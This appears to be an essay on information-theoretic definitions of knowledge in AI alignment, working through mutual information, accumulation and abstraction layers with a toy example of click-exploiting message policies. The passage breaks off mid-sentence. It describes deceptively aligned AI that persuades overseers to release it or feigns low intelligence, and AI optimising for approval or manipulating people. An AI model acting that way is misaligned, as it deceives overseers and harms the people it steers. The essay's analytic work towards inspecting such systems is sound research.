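# Information-Theoretic Definitions of Knowledge, Tested on Policies That Exploit People

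## The question, and a policy that exploits people without predicting them

An information-theoretic definition of knowledge is an attempt to determine what a system knows from its physical state and how that state varies with the rest of the world. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that act as their makers intend, have proposed several. Alex Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, used the example of a robot vacuum to explain why he wanted one. If its owner discovered that the vacuum had been storing video of the people in the house, that would be a minor worry. Flint would worry much more, and might switch the vacuum off, if it had used those recordings to build a sophisticated model of human psychology, even if the video already contained all the data used to build the model. The difference between the two cases therefore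 can't be the amount of data on the disk.

Flint wanted a way to find out what a system knows without questioning it, mainly because the system may answer deceptively. He was concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system comes to understand its training process and then produces whatever outputs will persuade its overseers to release it. Such a system must have learned a good deal about its training, but its overseers could not rely on its answers about what it had learned. A commenter under the post, duck_master, suggested looking at what a system would bet on. Flint replied that a deceptive system might accept losing money now to look unintelligent. He wanted a definition that would let an inspector examine the system's internals directly, though he acknowledged that this might be impossible.

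With such a definition, developers could check before release whether a system is capable of building up unexpectedly detailed knowledge. They could also watch for that build-up after release and shut the system down, or limit its power by limiting what it learns. These uses all depend on the claim, which Flint labels a hypothesis, that knowledge of one's environment is a prerequisite for power over it. That is plausible for humans but much less obvious for a system that has simply been through a very large amount of trial and error.

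Proposals to build AI without models of humans also need a definition, because they assume that somebody can tell whether a system contains such a model. Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for such AI in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers run it on invented city data, and the designs look good. If the AI contains a model of what people approve of, this is weak evidence that the designs are good, because the AI may have optimised for approval at the expense of transport. Without such a model, the same result is stronger evidence. A good psychological model also makes it easier to manipulate people, so Kumar and Garrabrant would like little overlap between what the AI knows and what people prefer, in case a bug puts that knowledge to bad use. They also note that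 when developers repeatedly reject flawed designs and adjust the AI, the process favours outputs that fool the developers, even if nothing inside the AI models them. They judge this pressure weaker than optimisation inside the AI, but from argument, not measurement. Training a policy on people's responses runs this process deliberately, many thousands of times.

### What Flint asks of a definition

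Flint imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Somebody points to one region and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what would have to be true of the physics for the claim to be right. He asks the same about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. There, the person testing the claim doesn't know how the supposed knowledge is encoded, or where an agent would end and its environment begin.

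Flint's requirements for a definition of knowledge follow from that picture. The definition should give necessary and sufficient conditions, and under it anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future must count as accumulating knowledge. It should work at the level of physics, defining what it means for knowledge to accumulate in a region of space without assuming any particular structure inside or outside that region. It may not take "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion, although it may define either one along the way. Flint would accept a definition that met these requirements even if nobody could apply it to a real machine this decade.

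The requirement about influence is the harder one to meet. Anything that steers people effectively must count as having knowledge, so a definition fails if even one such thing knows nothing by that definition. The requirement about physics rules out the usual shortcut of starting with an agent that holds prior probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a summary under the post that this kind of probability theory describes how we ought to build agents that have knowledge, whereas humans have plenty of it without being ideal Bayesian reasoners.

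Two of Flint's requirements are also in tension. He is looking for information that is "action-ready", which is why the video worries him less than the model. But he would be concerned about the vacuum's model of psychology even if the vacuum never acted on it, so an inspector would have to be able to find action-readiness in a machine that does nothing. *The accumulation of knowledge*, the 2021 series that the post opens, tries four definitions and finds a counterexample to each. That series and related work offer five main proposals, which define knowledge as mutual information with the world, information that accumulates in a region, information the system acts on, information that can be used to predict, or a world model that the system could report.

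### Policies, black-box search and two quantities

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In current AI the rule is usually a trained neural network, but a thermostat's rule (heat on below 19 degrees, off above 21) is also a policy. Black-box optimisation finds policies by trying many candidates, scoring them, and keeping and varying those that score well, without ever representing why they do. Flint expected that large searches of this kind might eventually produce very powerful policies whose inner workings their developers hardly understand, and that some would have more influence than anyone had planned.

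If the score depends on how people respond, the search will keep policies that use regularities in people's responses, whether or not any engineer has thought about those regularities. Here, an exploitative policy is one that gains reward in this way and outputs actions, never forecasts about people. The term describes where the reward comes from and doesn't imply malice or a plan.

To ask how much such a policy knows, one needs a measure of information, and two quantities do most of the work. The first is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), *Entropy and Divergence*, a chapter of Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, defines it as

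H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values X can take. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has only 0.29 bits, since one can nearly always guess the result.

The second quantity is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

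I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, averaged over the values of Y. The mutual information also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. This form is symmetric, so Y carries exactly as much information about X as X does about Y. If X is a fair coin toss, the mutual information is one bit when Y is a perfect copy of X and zero when Y is a separate toss.

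Both quantities are properties of probability distributions, so neither has a value for a single coin lying on a table or a single state of a machine. To define the mutual information between a machine and the world, one has to consider a set of ways the world might have been, called the ensemble of worlds, give each a probability, and see how the machine's state varies across them. It will matter a good deal who chooses the ensemble and how.

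### The wording example

We can compare the proposals using a small example. A service sends people messages to get them to click. It can use an urgent wording ("Reply today or lose your place") or a flattering one ("We picked this for someone with your judgement"). In some possible worlds people respond better to urgency, in the others to flattery, and the variable T records which. Each value has probability 1/2, so T has an entropy of one bit. Within any one world, T stays fixed. People click a message 30% of the time if it uses the more effective wording and 10% of the time if it uses the other, and each click is independent of the rest.

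A single trial gives very little information about T. If the recipient of one urgent message clicks, the probability that people prefer urgency rises from 0.5 to 0.75; if not, it falls to about 0.44. Clicks are rare, so the uncertainty about T, averaged over both outcomes, drops only from 1 bit to about 0.953. The mutual information between T and the result of one trial is therefore roughly 0.047 bits, and learning T from clicks takes a fair number of them.

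Five systems differ in what they hold and what they do.

**A, the trained exploiter.** A black-box search sends out trial messages in both wordings, counts the clicks, and keeps the wording with more. (A tie goes to whichever wording happened to go out first, the order being random.) About twenty trials of each wording are enough for the search to pick the effective one 95% of the time. The result is one stored bit, W, which equals T with probability 0.95. The finished policy sends W to everybody, for ever. It keeps no counts and nothing about why W won, and it never outputs a statement about anyone. Its click rate is

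0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.285 + 0.005 = 0.29.

People click 30% of the time in worlds where W is right and 10% of the time in worlds where it is wrong. The 29% figure is the average over the ensemble.

**B, the reactive exploiter.** This policy repeats a wording after a click and switches after a message that nobody clicks. All it carries from one message to the next is which wording it sent last and whether that worked. To find its click rate, let e be the long-run share of messages in the effective wording. After an effective message the policy stays put with probability 0.30, and after an ineffective one it switches to the effective wording with probability 0.90. In the long run the share must reproduce itself:

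e = 0.30e + 0.90(1 − e), so 1.6e = 0.9 and e = 0.5625.

The click rate is then 0.5625 × 0.30 + 0.4375 × 0.10 = 0.2125. If a coin toss chooses the first message, the policy's chance of sending the effective wording goes 50%, 60%, 54%, 57.6%, and so on, quickly approaching 56.25% from alternating sides.

**C, the recorder,** sends wordings at random, which gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. It also holds the full log of the trials from which the search computed W. Anyone who read the log could quickly work out W, but the recorder doesn't use it.

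**D, the locked log.** This is C's log, encrypted with a public key, which anyone can use to lock a file. The key is stored next to the file, but somebody has destroyed the matching private key, which is needed to unlock it. The file and the public key together still determine the original log, because with unlimited computing power one could encrypt every possible log until one matched the file. No realistic amount of computing would recover it.

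**E, the forecaster,** holds the same bit W as the trained exploiter, obtained from the same trials. It outputs a prediction of which wording works, is right 95% of the time, and sends nothing to anyone.

| System | What it holds | What it does | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained exploiter | One bit W, right with probability 0.95 | Always sends W | 29% |
| B, reactive exploiter | Last wording and its result | Repeats after a click, otherwise switches | 21.25% |
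| C, recorder | Full log of the trials | Sends wordings at random | 20% |
| D, locked log | The same log, encrypted, and the public key | Nothing | No messages |
| E, forecaster | The same bit W | States which wording works | No messages |

A sender that always knew T would reach 30%, ten points above random sending. The trained exploiter gains nine of those ten points, and the reactive one gains 1.25.

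The example leaves out almost everything about real systems. A policy trained on millions of responses would hold many settings like W, tied to factors such as time of day, topic and a reader's past behaviour, and nobody could list them. Reducing them to one bit lets us compute every quantity, but "one bit about which wording works" sounds too slight to count as knowledge, and some of the reluctance people feel about A may come from its size alone.

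### What a good definition should deliver

The forecaster (E) is the easiest case. Because of the trial results, its announcements about people are true far more often than chance would allow. In everyday speech, it knows which wording works, at least roughly. But a definition has to reach that verdict without trusting the announcements. Someone who inspects only the forecaster's internals should be able to find the knowledge there, and should find it equally well in a forecaster built to announce the opposite of W.

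That makes it hard to deny that the trained exploiter (A) has knowledge. It holds the same bit as the forecaster, from the same trials and with the same reliability. The only difference is that the exploiter outputs the bit as a message to a stranger, while the forecaster outputs it as a sentence about strangers. Flint's requirement about influence also favors counting the bit as knowledge. The policy raises clicks from 20% to 29% because of a fact about people, and a definition under which it knows nothing would exclude the kind of system Flint set out to catch.

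One could still deny that the policy knows anything about people. W might just be a setting that happens to suit them, left behind by a process that did all the learning. The policy would go on sending W if people's tastes reversed tomorrow. It has no concept of a person or a click, and it determines only which wording to send. On this view, the search had knowledge and the policy is merely its product. Flint would reject this division. He counts the genome as knowledge accumulated by natural selection over many lifetimes, and he says that for his purposes there is no particular need to separate that from what an animal learns in one lifetime. Readers who agree with him about genes should probably count W as knowledge too, though anyone who thinks a moth's attraction to light isn't knowledge will want more than W before using the word.

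The disagreement about the recorder (C) is one of degree. Flint's reaction to the vacuum's video suggests that the log should count for less than a usable result drawn from it, so C should rank below A and E, though perhaps not at zero. But W came from the log, and any measure that only counts information will have difficulty ranking an extract above its source. There is also a respectable view that this ranking is a mistake. The commenter duck_master argued that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge, and accepted that a rock in orbit has knowledge of human affairs, since light from the Earth leaves traces in its surface.

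The locked log (D) tests how far one is willing to take that view. It holds everything the recorder's log holds, but nobody will ever use it. Most people would say that any knowledge in the log is now lost. duck_master considered a similar case, a computer that stores cryptographic hashes (scrambled fingerprints that nobody can feasibly reverse) of everything it observes. After some discussion, duck_master concluded that the computer has knowledge but no actionable knowledge, because its representation of the facts is not simple enough to act on. Flint doubted that simplicity could be the whole difference. Marks carved in wood to record the moon's path over many nights are very simple, yet they do not give anyone the power that a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does. In any case, a definition that suits Flint's purposes should distinguish C from D, because an owner has some reason to worry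 about a readable log of human behaviour and almost none to worry about an unreadable one.

Flint's own commitments seem to conflict over the reactive exploiter (B). In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), a later post in his series, he describes a go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects a little, and carries on round the track. He says that it builds no model of the world and only reacts to what it has just observed, and he uses it as his example of a system without knowledge of the course. The reactive exploiter is similar, since it only reacts to people's indifference. Yet it sends the effective wording more often than not, in worlds of either kind, and gets more clicks than chance. If that is goal-directed influence, however weak, the requirement about influence implies that the reactive exploiter must accumulate knowledge.

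Setting a threshold that treats 1.25 points as too little influence to matter would not solve the problem, because the figure depends on the assumed click rates. If people clicked the effective wording 90% of the time and the other 10%, the same rule would send the effective wording nine times out of ten, and its click rate would be 82%. Alternatively, one could say that the knowledge lies in the rule itself, which suits any world where what worked once is likely to work again. Then the designer of the rule, or the search that found it, put in a general fact about people, and the policy picks up the particular fact anew with every click and loses it almost at once. Careful people can disagree about whether holding T so briefly is a small amount of knowledge or none, and a definition that gives either answer for a clear reason would be useful.

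## Knowledge as mutual information with the world

Under the simplest proposal, a region knows about a fact to the extent that its state has mutual information with that fact, and knowledge accumulates when the mutual information rises. The definition does not require specifying what the region is for or whether it contains an agent.

Mutual information does not depend on how information is encoded. This gives it an advantage over an idea Flint considered earlier, that a map accumulates knowledge as it comes to resemble its territory. Resemblance works for a paper chart but fails for a map in computer memory, where the coastline is stored as a pattern of electric charges that doesn't look like a coastline. Flint imagines a computer in his shipping container that scans the interior with a camera, finds a certain object and records its location. If someone sets up the container many times with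 the object in different places, the computer's memory will vary with the object's location, however the computer represents it. After enough runs, an observer who measured only the arrangement of matter could detect this relationship without knowing that any of the matter was a computer.

Information is also plausibly necessary for knowledge. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, gives a physical argument for this. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary gatekeeper that lets fast gas molecules through a door in one direction and slow ones in the other, so that one side heats up and the other cools. It can sort the molecules only if its own state correlates with their motion. To get that correlation it must interact with them, which produces enough entropy to offset the reduction from sorting. A demon with true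 beliefs about molecules it had never observed could run a refrigerator without using energy, which the second law forbids. Flint takes this to show that knowledge requires information, though he denies that information is enough. The trained exploiter (A) meets the requirement indirectly. The finished policy has never observed anyone, but the search that produced it used observations of people, and W retains what the search found.

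Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thinks the field should start from "knowledge is just mutual information" despite the definition's obvious problems. He wants to keep the theory of agency simple at the bottom and build richer kinds of knowledge on top. In his account, any physical object has a point of view in a thin sense, and it knows about an event if the two share mutual information. He draws the boundary this widely to avoid leaving out anybody who matters, and he doesn't claim that screws and rocks are conscious. Flint liked the simplicity but doubted that the theory needed points of view, since physics describes gravity and entropy without them. Another commenter asked how this approach differed from Flint's method of proposing a definition, breaking it and repairing it. The two may not differ much in practice, except that Demski doesn't think a rock that "knows" things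 refutes the definition. He thinks it shows that the next layer has to add something. His own next layer concerns whether information helps an object reach a goal.

### How many bits the five systems hold

For A the calculation is short. Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. An observer who reads W still faces a 5% chance that it is wrong, so the one bit of uncertainty about T falls to h(0.95), and

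I(T;W) = 1 − h(0.95) = 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

The forecaster (E) holds the same 0.71 bits, and so would a forecaster built to announce the opposite of W.

The recorder (C) must hold at least 0.71 bits about T, because anyone can compute W from its log. With twenty trials of each wording, the log holds about 0.81 bits about T, because it also records the margin, which W discards. W is the same whether the urgent wording led by six clicks or by one, but a lead of six makes it nearly certain that people prefer urgency, while a lead of one makes it only 79% likely.

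The locked log (D) also holds 0.81 bits, since the file and the key still determine the original log and encryption can't add information. Mutual information doesn't depend on how long it would take to get the information out.

Between messages, the reactive exploiter (B) stores the last wording it sent and whether that wording got a click. After a click, the last wording is the effective one with probability 0.79. After silence, the odds are exactly even, because B sends the effective wording more often but the ineffective one fails more often, and the two effects cancel. Since B gets a click 21.25% of the time, its state holds about 0.057 bits about T on average. B's choice of what to send next is right with probability 0.5625, so it carries only 1 − h(0.5625) = 0.011 bits. B's rule therefore loses about four-fifths of the information in its state, mainly because it treats silence as evidence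 about which wording works.

### What behaviour reveals about storage

These losses are instances of a general theorem. Suppose that T influences a system's state S, and that S determines the message M, perhaps with the help of coin tosses that have nothing to do with T. The data-processing inequality states that

I(T;M) ≤ I(T;S).

S and M together give the same total information about T whichever is read first. Reading S first gives I(T;S), and M then adds nothing, because M is computed only from S and irrelevant coin tosses. Reading M first gives I(T;M), and S then adds zero or more. So I(T;M) can't be larger than I(T;S).

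People usually cite the theorem to warn that processing cannot improve data, but it can also provide evidence about what is inside a system. If a policy's messages track T across the ensemble, its state must hold at least as much information about T as the messages do. This argument does not depend on predictions, so successful exploitation can show that a policy holds information about people even if it has never output a statement about anyone.

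In the wording example, the click rate alone is enough to set a minimum on the sender's information about T. A sender that uses the effective wording with probability q has an average click rate of 0.10 + 0.20q, so a rate of 29% means that q is 0.95. Anyone who saw a message and learned whether its wording was the effective one could work out T. The uncertainty about T, given the message, therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the message used the effective wording, which is h(q). The sender must therefore hold at least 1 − h(q) bits about T. For A this minimum is 0.71 bits, which is exactly what W contains. The minimum is zero for a sender with a 20% click rate and one full bit for a sender at 30%. It is also 0.71 bits for a sender at 11%, because choosing the wrong wording that reliably requires information about T too.

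| System | Bits about T in its state | Bits its behaviour certifies |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained exploiter | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B, reactive exploiter | 0.057 | 0.011 |
| C, recorder | 0.81 | 0 |
| D, locked log | 0.81 | 0 |
| E, forecaster | 0.71 | 0.71 |

C and D show that behaviour gives only a lower bound on how much information a system has, since a system can hold any amount that it doesn't use or that it hides. Success in one world does not establish knowledge. A policy hard-coded to use "urgent" would score 30% in half the worlds and 10% in the rest, and its 20% average would correctly provide no evidence of knowledge.

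The calculation also has to use the action at a single moment. Over ten thousand messages, B would send one wording clearly more often than the other, so its behaviour would reveal T almost perfectly. But B never held that much information at once, because it received the information from people one click at a time and lost it almost as fast. An inspector who applied the inequality to the whole history would attribute to B knowledge that was in its surroundings.

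### A bound from changes in the environment

The inequality needs somebody to observe what the policy does, or at least to know how its actions translate into clicks. A result from control theory needs only the state of the environment before and after. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a physics letter of 2000, compared open-loop controllers, which act without any information about the system they control, with closed-loop controllers, which observe it first. Write X for the system's state before the controller acts, X′ for its state afterwards and U for the action. Their theorem is

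H(X) − H(X′) ≤ Δ + I(X;U),

where Δ is the most entropy that any open-loop controller could remove, starting from any distribution over X. Each bit of information about the system buys at most one extra bit of order. If a controller removes more entropy than Δ, the excess is a floor under its information.

Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove the bound by grouping all the runs by the action the controller took. Within the group where it took action u, the controller behaves like an open-loop controller that always takes u, except that its observations have narrowed the starting distribution. Entropy therefore falls by at most Δ in each group. The narrowing reduces average entropy by H(X) − H(X|U), which is I(X;U). Recombining the groups cannot lower entropy, so the total reduction is at most Δ + I(X;U).

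Their standard example is a controller that can leave a bit alone or flip it. Without information, it can't make a fair bit any more predictable, so Δ is zero. If it reads the bit through a sensor with error rate e, it can set the bit to 0 with probability 1 − e. This removes 1 − h(e) bits of entropy, exactly the information the sensor supplied. The trained exploiter fits this pattern. Let X indicate whether the urgent wording would be the wrong one. The sender can keep that wording or switch to flattery, and X′ indicates whether the message sent is wrong. X is a fair coin, and under A only 5% of messages are wrong, so A has removed 0.71 bits of entropy and must hold at least 0.71 bits of information about people.

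The theorem measures control by the loss of entropy, but exploitation need not reduce entropy. Under random sending, the probability of a click is 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Under A, the probability is 29% and the entropy is 0.87 bits. A has made people's responses harder to predict, so applying the bound to clicks doesn't show that A has any information. The bound also fails to show this if the sender may withhold a message and a withheld message counts as "not wrong". A sender with no information can then guarantee that no message is ever wrong, so Δ rises to a full bit, which exceeds A's entropy reduction of 0.71 bits. Touchette and Lloyd make the general point that a controller that can force many states into one doesn't need information.

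*Proof Explained*, a step-by-step guide to the theorem, lists as an open problem whether a version exists for expected utility, the average of whatever the policy is trying to get. The obvious version fails because Δ lets the open-loop controller choose its starting distribution. A sender without information could choose the worlds where everybody prefers urgency and would reach 30%, the most any sender can get, so there would be no improvement for information to explain. The floor of 1 − h(q) avoids this problem only because it fixes the ensemble in advance.

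The guide also points out that the theorem concerns information about the environment's state, and does not establish whether a policy models the environment's dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. T is part of the dynamics because it describes how people respond to messages. It looks like a state only because it varies across the worlds in the ensemble.

### Who chooses the ensemble

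Suppose people in the actual world prefer the urgent wording. If the ensemble contains only that world, T has one possible value and zero entropy, so its mutual information with anything else is zero. The trained exploiter still sends the urgent wording and gets its 30%, but by this measure neither it nor a psychologist who has spent a career studying persuasion knows anything about people's preference. To claim that a policy knows a general fact about people, one needs a distribution over how people might have been.

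The number of bits depends heavily on that distribution. If the search still picks the right wording 95% of the time in worlds of either kind, W holds only 0.30 bits about T when urgency is the better wording in 90% of the worlds, and 0.04 bits when it is better in 99%. The contents of the policy's disk are the same in both cases, but an inspector who already felt sure that urgency works would have less to learn from them.

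What varies along with T matters just as much. The 0.71 bits come from running the search again in every world, so that W can change with people's tastes. If the same finished policy file is copied into worlds with different tastes, W never changes and its mutual information with T is zero. The 0.71 bits are therefore a property of the whole process of search and policy. This suits Flint, given his view of the genome, but is less useful to an inspector who has one file and no other worlds to compare it with.

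The mathematics doesn't settle who should choose the probability distribution. Flint would run many simulations of the system, but somebody still has to choose their starting conditions. Touchette and Lloyd let the probabilities represent an unknown environment, noise or dynamics that the modeller has left out, which mixes facts about the world with gaps in somebody's model of it. Demski proposes that to think an object has knowledge is to have a model of the world that contains the mutual information, so the distribution comes from whoever makes the claim. This seems the most honest of the three approaches, though it fits poorly with Flint's hope for a definition at the level of physics. A developer could also get an ensemble from real variation, by training copies of a policy on populations with different tastes and checking whether the copies differ accordingly. The result would be about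 the training process and those populations, and might not hold for others.

This dependence on the odds is less damaging when we ask whether A holds any information than when we ask how much. As long as both kinds of world have some probability and the search runs afresh in each, W shares some information with T, whatever the exact odds. Two inspectors could disagree about whether A holds 0.71 bits or 0.04 and still agree that it holds some.

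The amount of information that an outsider can certify may depend on the ensemble, even when the true amount does not change. In an example from *Proof Explained*, a policy tries to match a five-bit string using the first four bits, which are all it can see. A match turns the environment's string to all zeros, and a miss leaves it unchanged. If all strings are equally likely, the Touchette–Lloyd bound certifies 1.17 bits of information. If every string ends in the digit the policy guesses, the bound certifies 3 bits. The true figure is 4 in both cases. Making the environment harsher, so that a miss scrambles the string, raises the certified figure to 4. An inspector who can choose the test conditions should therefore choose ones in which a blind policy does badly.

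Chloe Thompson, commenting under Flint's opening post, suggested a measure that needs only one world. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest such program when given r as input. The knowledge of x in a region with state r would be K(x) − K(x|r), or how much r shortens the program. One could apply this measure to an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing where the inscription came from. It would also count a map that was right by chance, which Thompson thought was a good thing. She soon withdrew much of the claim, because the measure does not account for how long the shortest program takes to run and because its average is close to ordinary mutual information. The measure does not help with the wording example either, because program length depends on the programming language by an amount that could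 easily exceed a single bit. It might work better for a policy with a large and detailed model of people.

Mathematical knowledge doesn't fit the definition. The sum of 1 and 1 is the same in every possible world, so it has no entropy and nothing can carry information about it. For mathematics, duck_master, who otherwise defends mutual information, relies on what an agent would answer or bet. This loses the advantage of not having to ask the agent.

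### The computer case and the rock

Flint's main objection is that, under this definition, knowledge exists nearly everywhere. The light that carries the object's location to the computer's camera also falls on the computer's case. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond in the case, so over time the case acquires an imprint that varies with the object's location. By this measure, the case might have as much knowledge of the object's location as the computer does. Flint applies the same reasoning to the orbiting rock that duck_master was willing to credit with knowledge of human affairs.

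The commenter TAG asked duck_master how knowledge could ever be absent if it were only mutual information. duck_master replied that knowledge in general can't be absent, but knowledge of a particular fact can be, if the object has no relationship to that fact. This condition rules out little in the wording example, because people who prefer urgency behave a little differently from people who prefer flattery, and their behaviour affects the light, heat and sound around them. A wall in a room where people read their messages would therefore have some information about T.

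One reply is that noise can hide the imprint. Other light, heat and stray collisions also mark the case, and an observer who doesn't know about them can't read the imprint. The noise acts like the key in a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before storing T, and reverses T if the coin lands heads. The stored bit then has no mutual information with T, although it has a full bit for anyone who also knows the result of the toss. If the disturbances hide the object's location as the coin toss hides T, the case has no knowledge of that location. Photographic film differs because its makers have kept other influences out.

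This reply is right about a perfect pad, but ordinary noise rarely hides a signal perfectly. Suppose each tiny mark on a wall matches T with probability 0.501, independently of the other marks. A single mark then holds about three millionths of a bit, but the majority of a million marks would match T about 98% of the time. Physical surfaces have room for far more than a million marks, so independent noise would not remove the rock's information about T, though a disturbance that affected all the marks together might. The pad also hides T only while the key stays outside the region. A larger region that included both the stored bit and the coin would contain all the information about T.

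Another reply is to measure more coarsely. The imprint on the case depends on very fine physical detail, so it disappears at ordinary precision, while the contents of the computer's memory remain. duck_master similarly says that the rock as a quantum object knows about human affairs, while the rock as a macroscopic object knows roughly what it consists of and how it cracked. Another commenter suggests that knowledge is stable under small disturbances. If the rock had started a few atoms to the left, it would have picked up a different imprint, whereas a ship moved by a few atoms would draw the same map of the coast.

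Coarse measurement separates the computer from its case, and it seems the better of the two replies. But someone has to choose how coarse the measurement should be. The charges in a memory chip are also very small, so it must be fine enough to register them but coarse enough to miss a broken bond next to them. An inspector who knows how the chip works can set the right level, but anyone else may lose the knowledge along with the noise, especially in a trained network, where something like W might consist of slight shifts in thousands of numbers. Flint's next definition is meant to derive the right level of detail from the system's own dynamics.

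Neither reply helps with the locked log, because its 0.81 bits are in an ordinary computer file that survives coarse measurement, and the inspector has the public key. Flint's diagnosis of the computer case is that mutual information ignores whether information is useful and accessible. That diagnosis also applies to D, even though D doesn't involve photons.

### Information about oneself

Flint's remaining counterexample is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. The computer is surely gaining knowledge, but any variable shares all its information with itself, I(X;X) = H(X), so the computer's mutual information with itself was already complete before it used the microscope. The same is true of a rock's mutual information with itself. Comparing the region with the whole container does not help, because the container includes the region,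 so the mutual information still equals the region's entropy.

Flint concludes that this quantity stays constant over time, which is not quite right, because the entropy of one part of a container can change as the part interacts with the rest. If a blank memory fills with random noise, its entropy rises, and so does its mutual information with itself. This strengthens the objection, since under this measure the memory would gain self-knowledge by filling with noise. Likewise, W has one bit of information about itself whether the search found the right wording or the wording was chosen by coin toss.

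A commenter proposed looking at the part of the computer that does the learning. If the region is the memory that receives the diagram and the target is the processor's layout, the two are separate variables, and their mutual information rises from zero as the diagram grows. This answers the example as Flint gives it. The inspector must examine the right region, but Flint's challenge always begins with someone pointing to one. An inspector worried about a policy that understands its own training would likewise compare the policy's state with facts about the training process across many runs in which those facts differ.

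## Knowledge as information that accumulates in a region

On the simplest reading, knowledge accumulates in a region of a closed system if the region's mutual information with the rest of the system rises over time. Flint's challenge about the shipping container concerns growth because a measure of what a region holds at one moment can't distinguish something that is learning from a locked library, which holds a great deal of information about the world but gains none. Measuring growth also suits Flint's aim of catching a deployed system while it is still building up unexpected knowledge.

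### Measuring growth

To measure growth, an inspector would rerun the system many times with the environment varied, as before, but compute the mutual information at a series of stopping times. In the wording example, the inspector reruns the search in equal numbers of worlds of each kind and notes which wording is leading at each stopping time. After one trial of each wording, the leader is the effective one in 60% of runs and carries roughly 0.03 bits of information about T. After five trials of each, these figures rise to 78% and 0.24 bits, and after twenty, to 95% and 0.71 bits. Because the mutual information increases, knowledge is accumulating in the memory where the search keeps its current leader.

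An inspector who doesn't know where to look has a much harder job. A 40-bit memory has about a trillion possible states, so a thousand runs would probably end in a thousand different states. Each state would appear with only one value of T, and a naive calculation would give a full bit of information about T even if the memory held random noise.

Biologists have a similar problem with genomes. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) relates the information in a genome to how differently the genome could have evolved under identical conditions. If selection fixes particular bases at n sites, it has accumulated 2n bits, because each site could have held any of four bases. At the remaining sites, a replicate population would probably end up with different bases. The paper's general measure compares the probabilities of outcomes under selection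 with their probabilities under mutation and chance alone.

This comparison needs only one kind of world. Where people prefer urgency, the search keeps the urgent wording 95% of the time, while a search that ignored clicks would keep it 50% of the time. The measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then

0.95 log₂(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.50) = 0.71 bits,

the same figure as before. But it captures how strongly selection shaped the result, which need not be how much the result reflects people. A bug that made the search always keep the urgent wording would score a full bit.

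The growth of information is easy to follow in simulations. *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks* describes artificial genomes that began with 2,000 base pairs and about 72 bits of information. Their information about the environment increased as they evolved towards the maximum size of 60,000 base pairs.

A trained network usually comes as one file produced from one dataset, so there are no reruns to compare. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues therefore measure how much shorter a description of the training data becomes when the network can help decode it. This practical method is related to the Kolmogorov measure that Chloe Thompson suggested. They trained GPT-type networks on random strings, so that there were no general patterns to learn. The stored information rose during training and levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter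 (one of the network's adjustable numbers). *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports a similar rise with lower ceilings of 1.7 bits per parameter for a time-series model and 1.0 for a vision model.

So researchers can already measure this kind of growth in real networks, at least when they choose the data. But the method of Morris and colleagues works only if the network assigns probabilities to the data, and an exploitative policy assigns none to clicks. An inspector would have to supply a rule that turned the policy's settings into predictions, and some of the measured information might then come from the rule.

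### Digital abstraction layers

The imprints that photons leave on a computer's case also build up over time, so requiring growth does not exclude them. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, the next post in his series, Flint tries to exclude them by deriving the right level of detail from the system's own dynamics. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's detailed physical states into coarser ones so that the present coarse state is enough to predict the next.

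The standard example is computer memory, where a cell stores a binary digit as a set of electrons that can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. The rest of the computer responds only to whether the cell is "high" or "low". Someone who knows whether each cell is high or low knows the next instruction and can work out the next pattern of highs and lows without knowing where any electron is.

In DNA, the atoms that make up a base can also sit in many slightly different positions. Flint groups these arrangements by which base they form (adenine, cytosine, guanine or thymine) and ignores arrangements that form none of the four. Each base then stores two bits, even though describing its atoms would take more.

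His remaining example is a construction in the Game of Life that runs a larger copy of the game. Each large cell consists of many thousands of small ones, and machinery made of small cells carries signals between neighbouring large cells. The large cells follow the same rules as the small ones, so an observer can predict the next pattern of large cells from the present one. Most ways of grouping small cells don't allow this. An observer who recorded only whether each row of the small board had an even or odd number of live cells could not predict the next record from the present one, because the next record depends on where in the rows the live cells are.

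Flint then proposes that knowledge accumulates in a region when there is a rise in mutual information between the coarse states of such a layer in that region and the detailed state of the whole system. This measure excludes the imprint of a photon that disturbs an electron in the computer's case, because the photon doesn't turn any memory cell from low to high, but it includes the location that the computer recorded as a pattern of highs and lows. Nobody has to choose how coarsely to measure, because that depends on which grouping's current states predict its later ones.

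Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give a precise version of this idea, developed for complex systems in general. They compare a macroscopic level with software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. Write X for the detailed state and Z for the coarse one. The coarse level is informationally closed if

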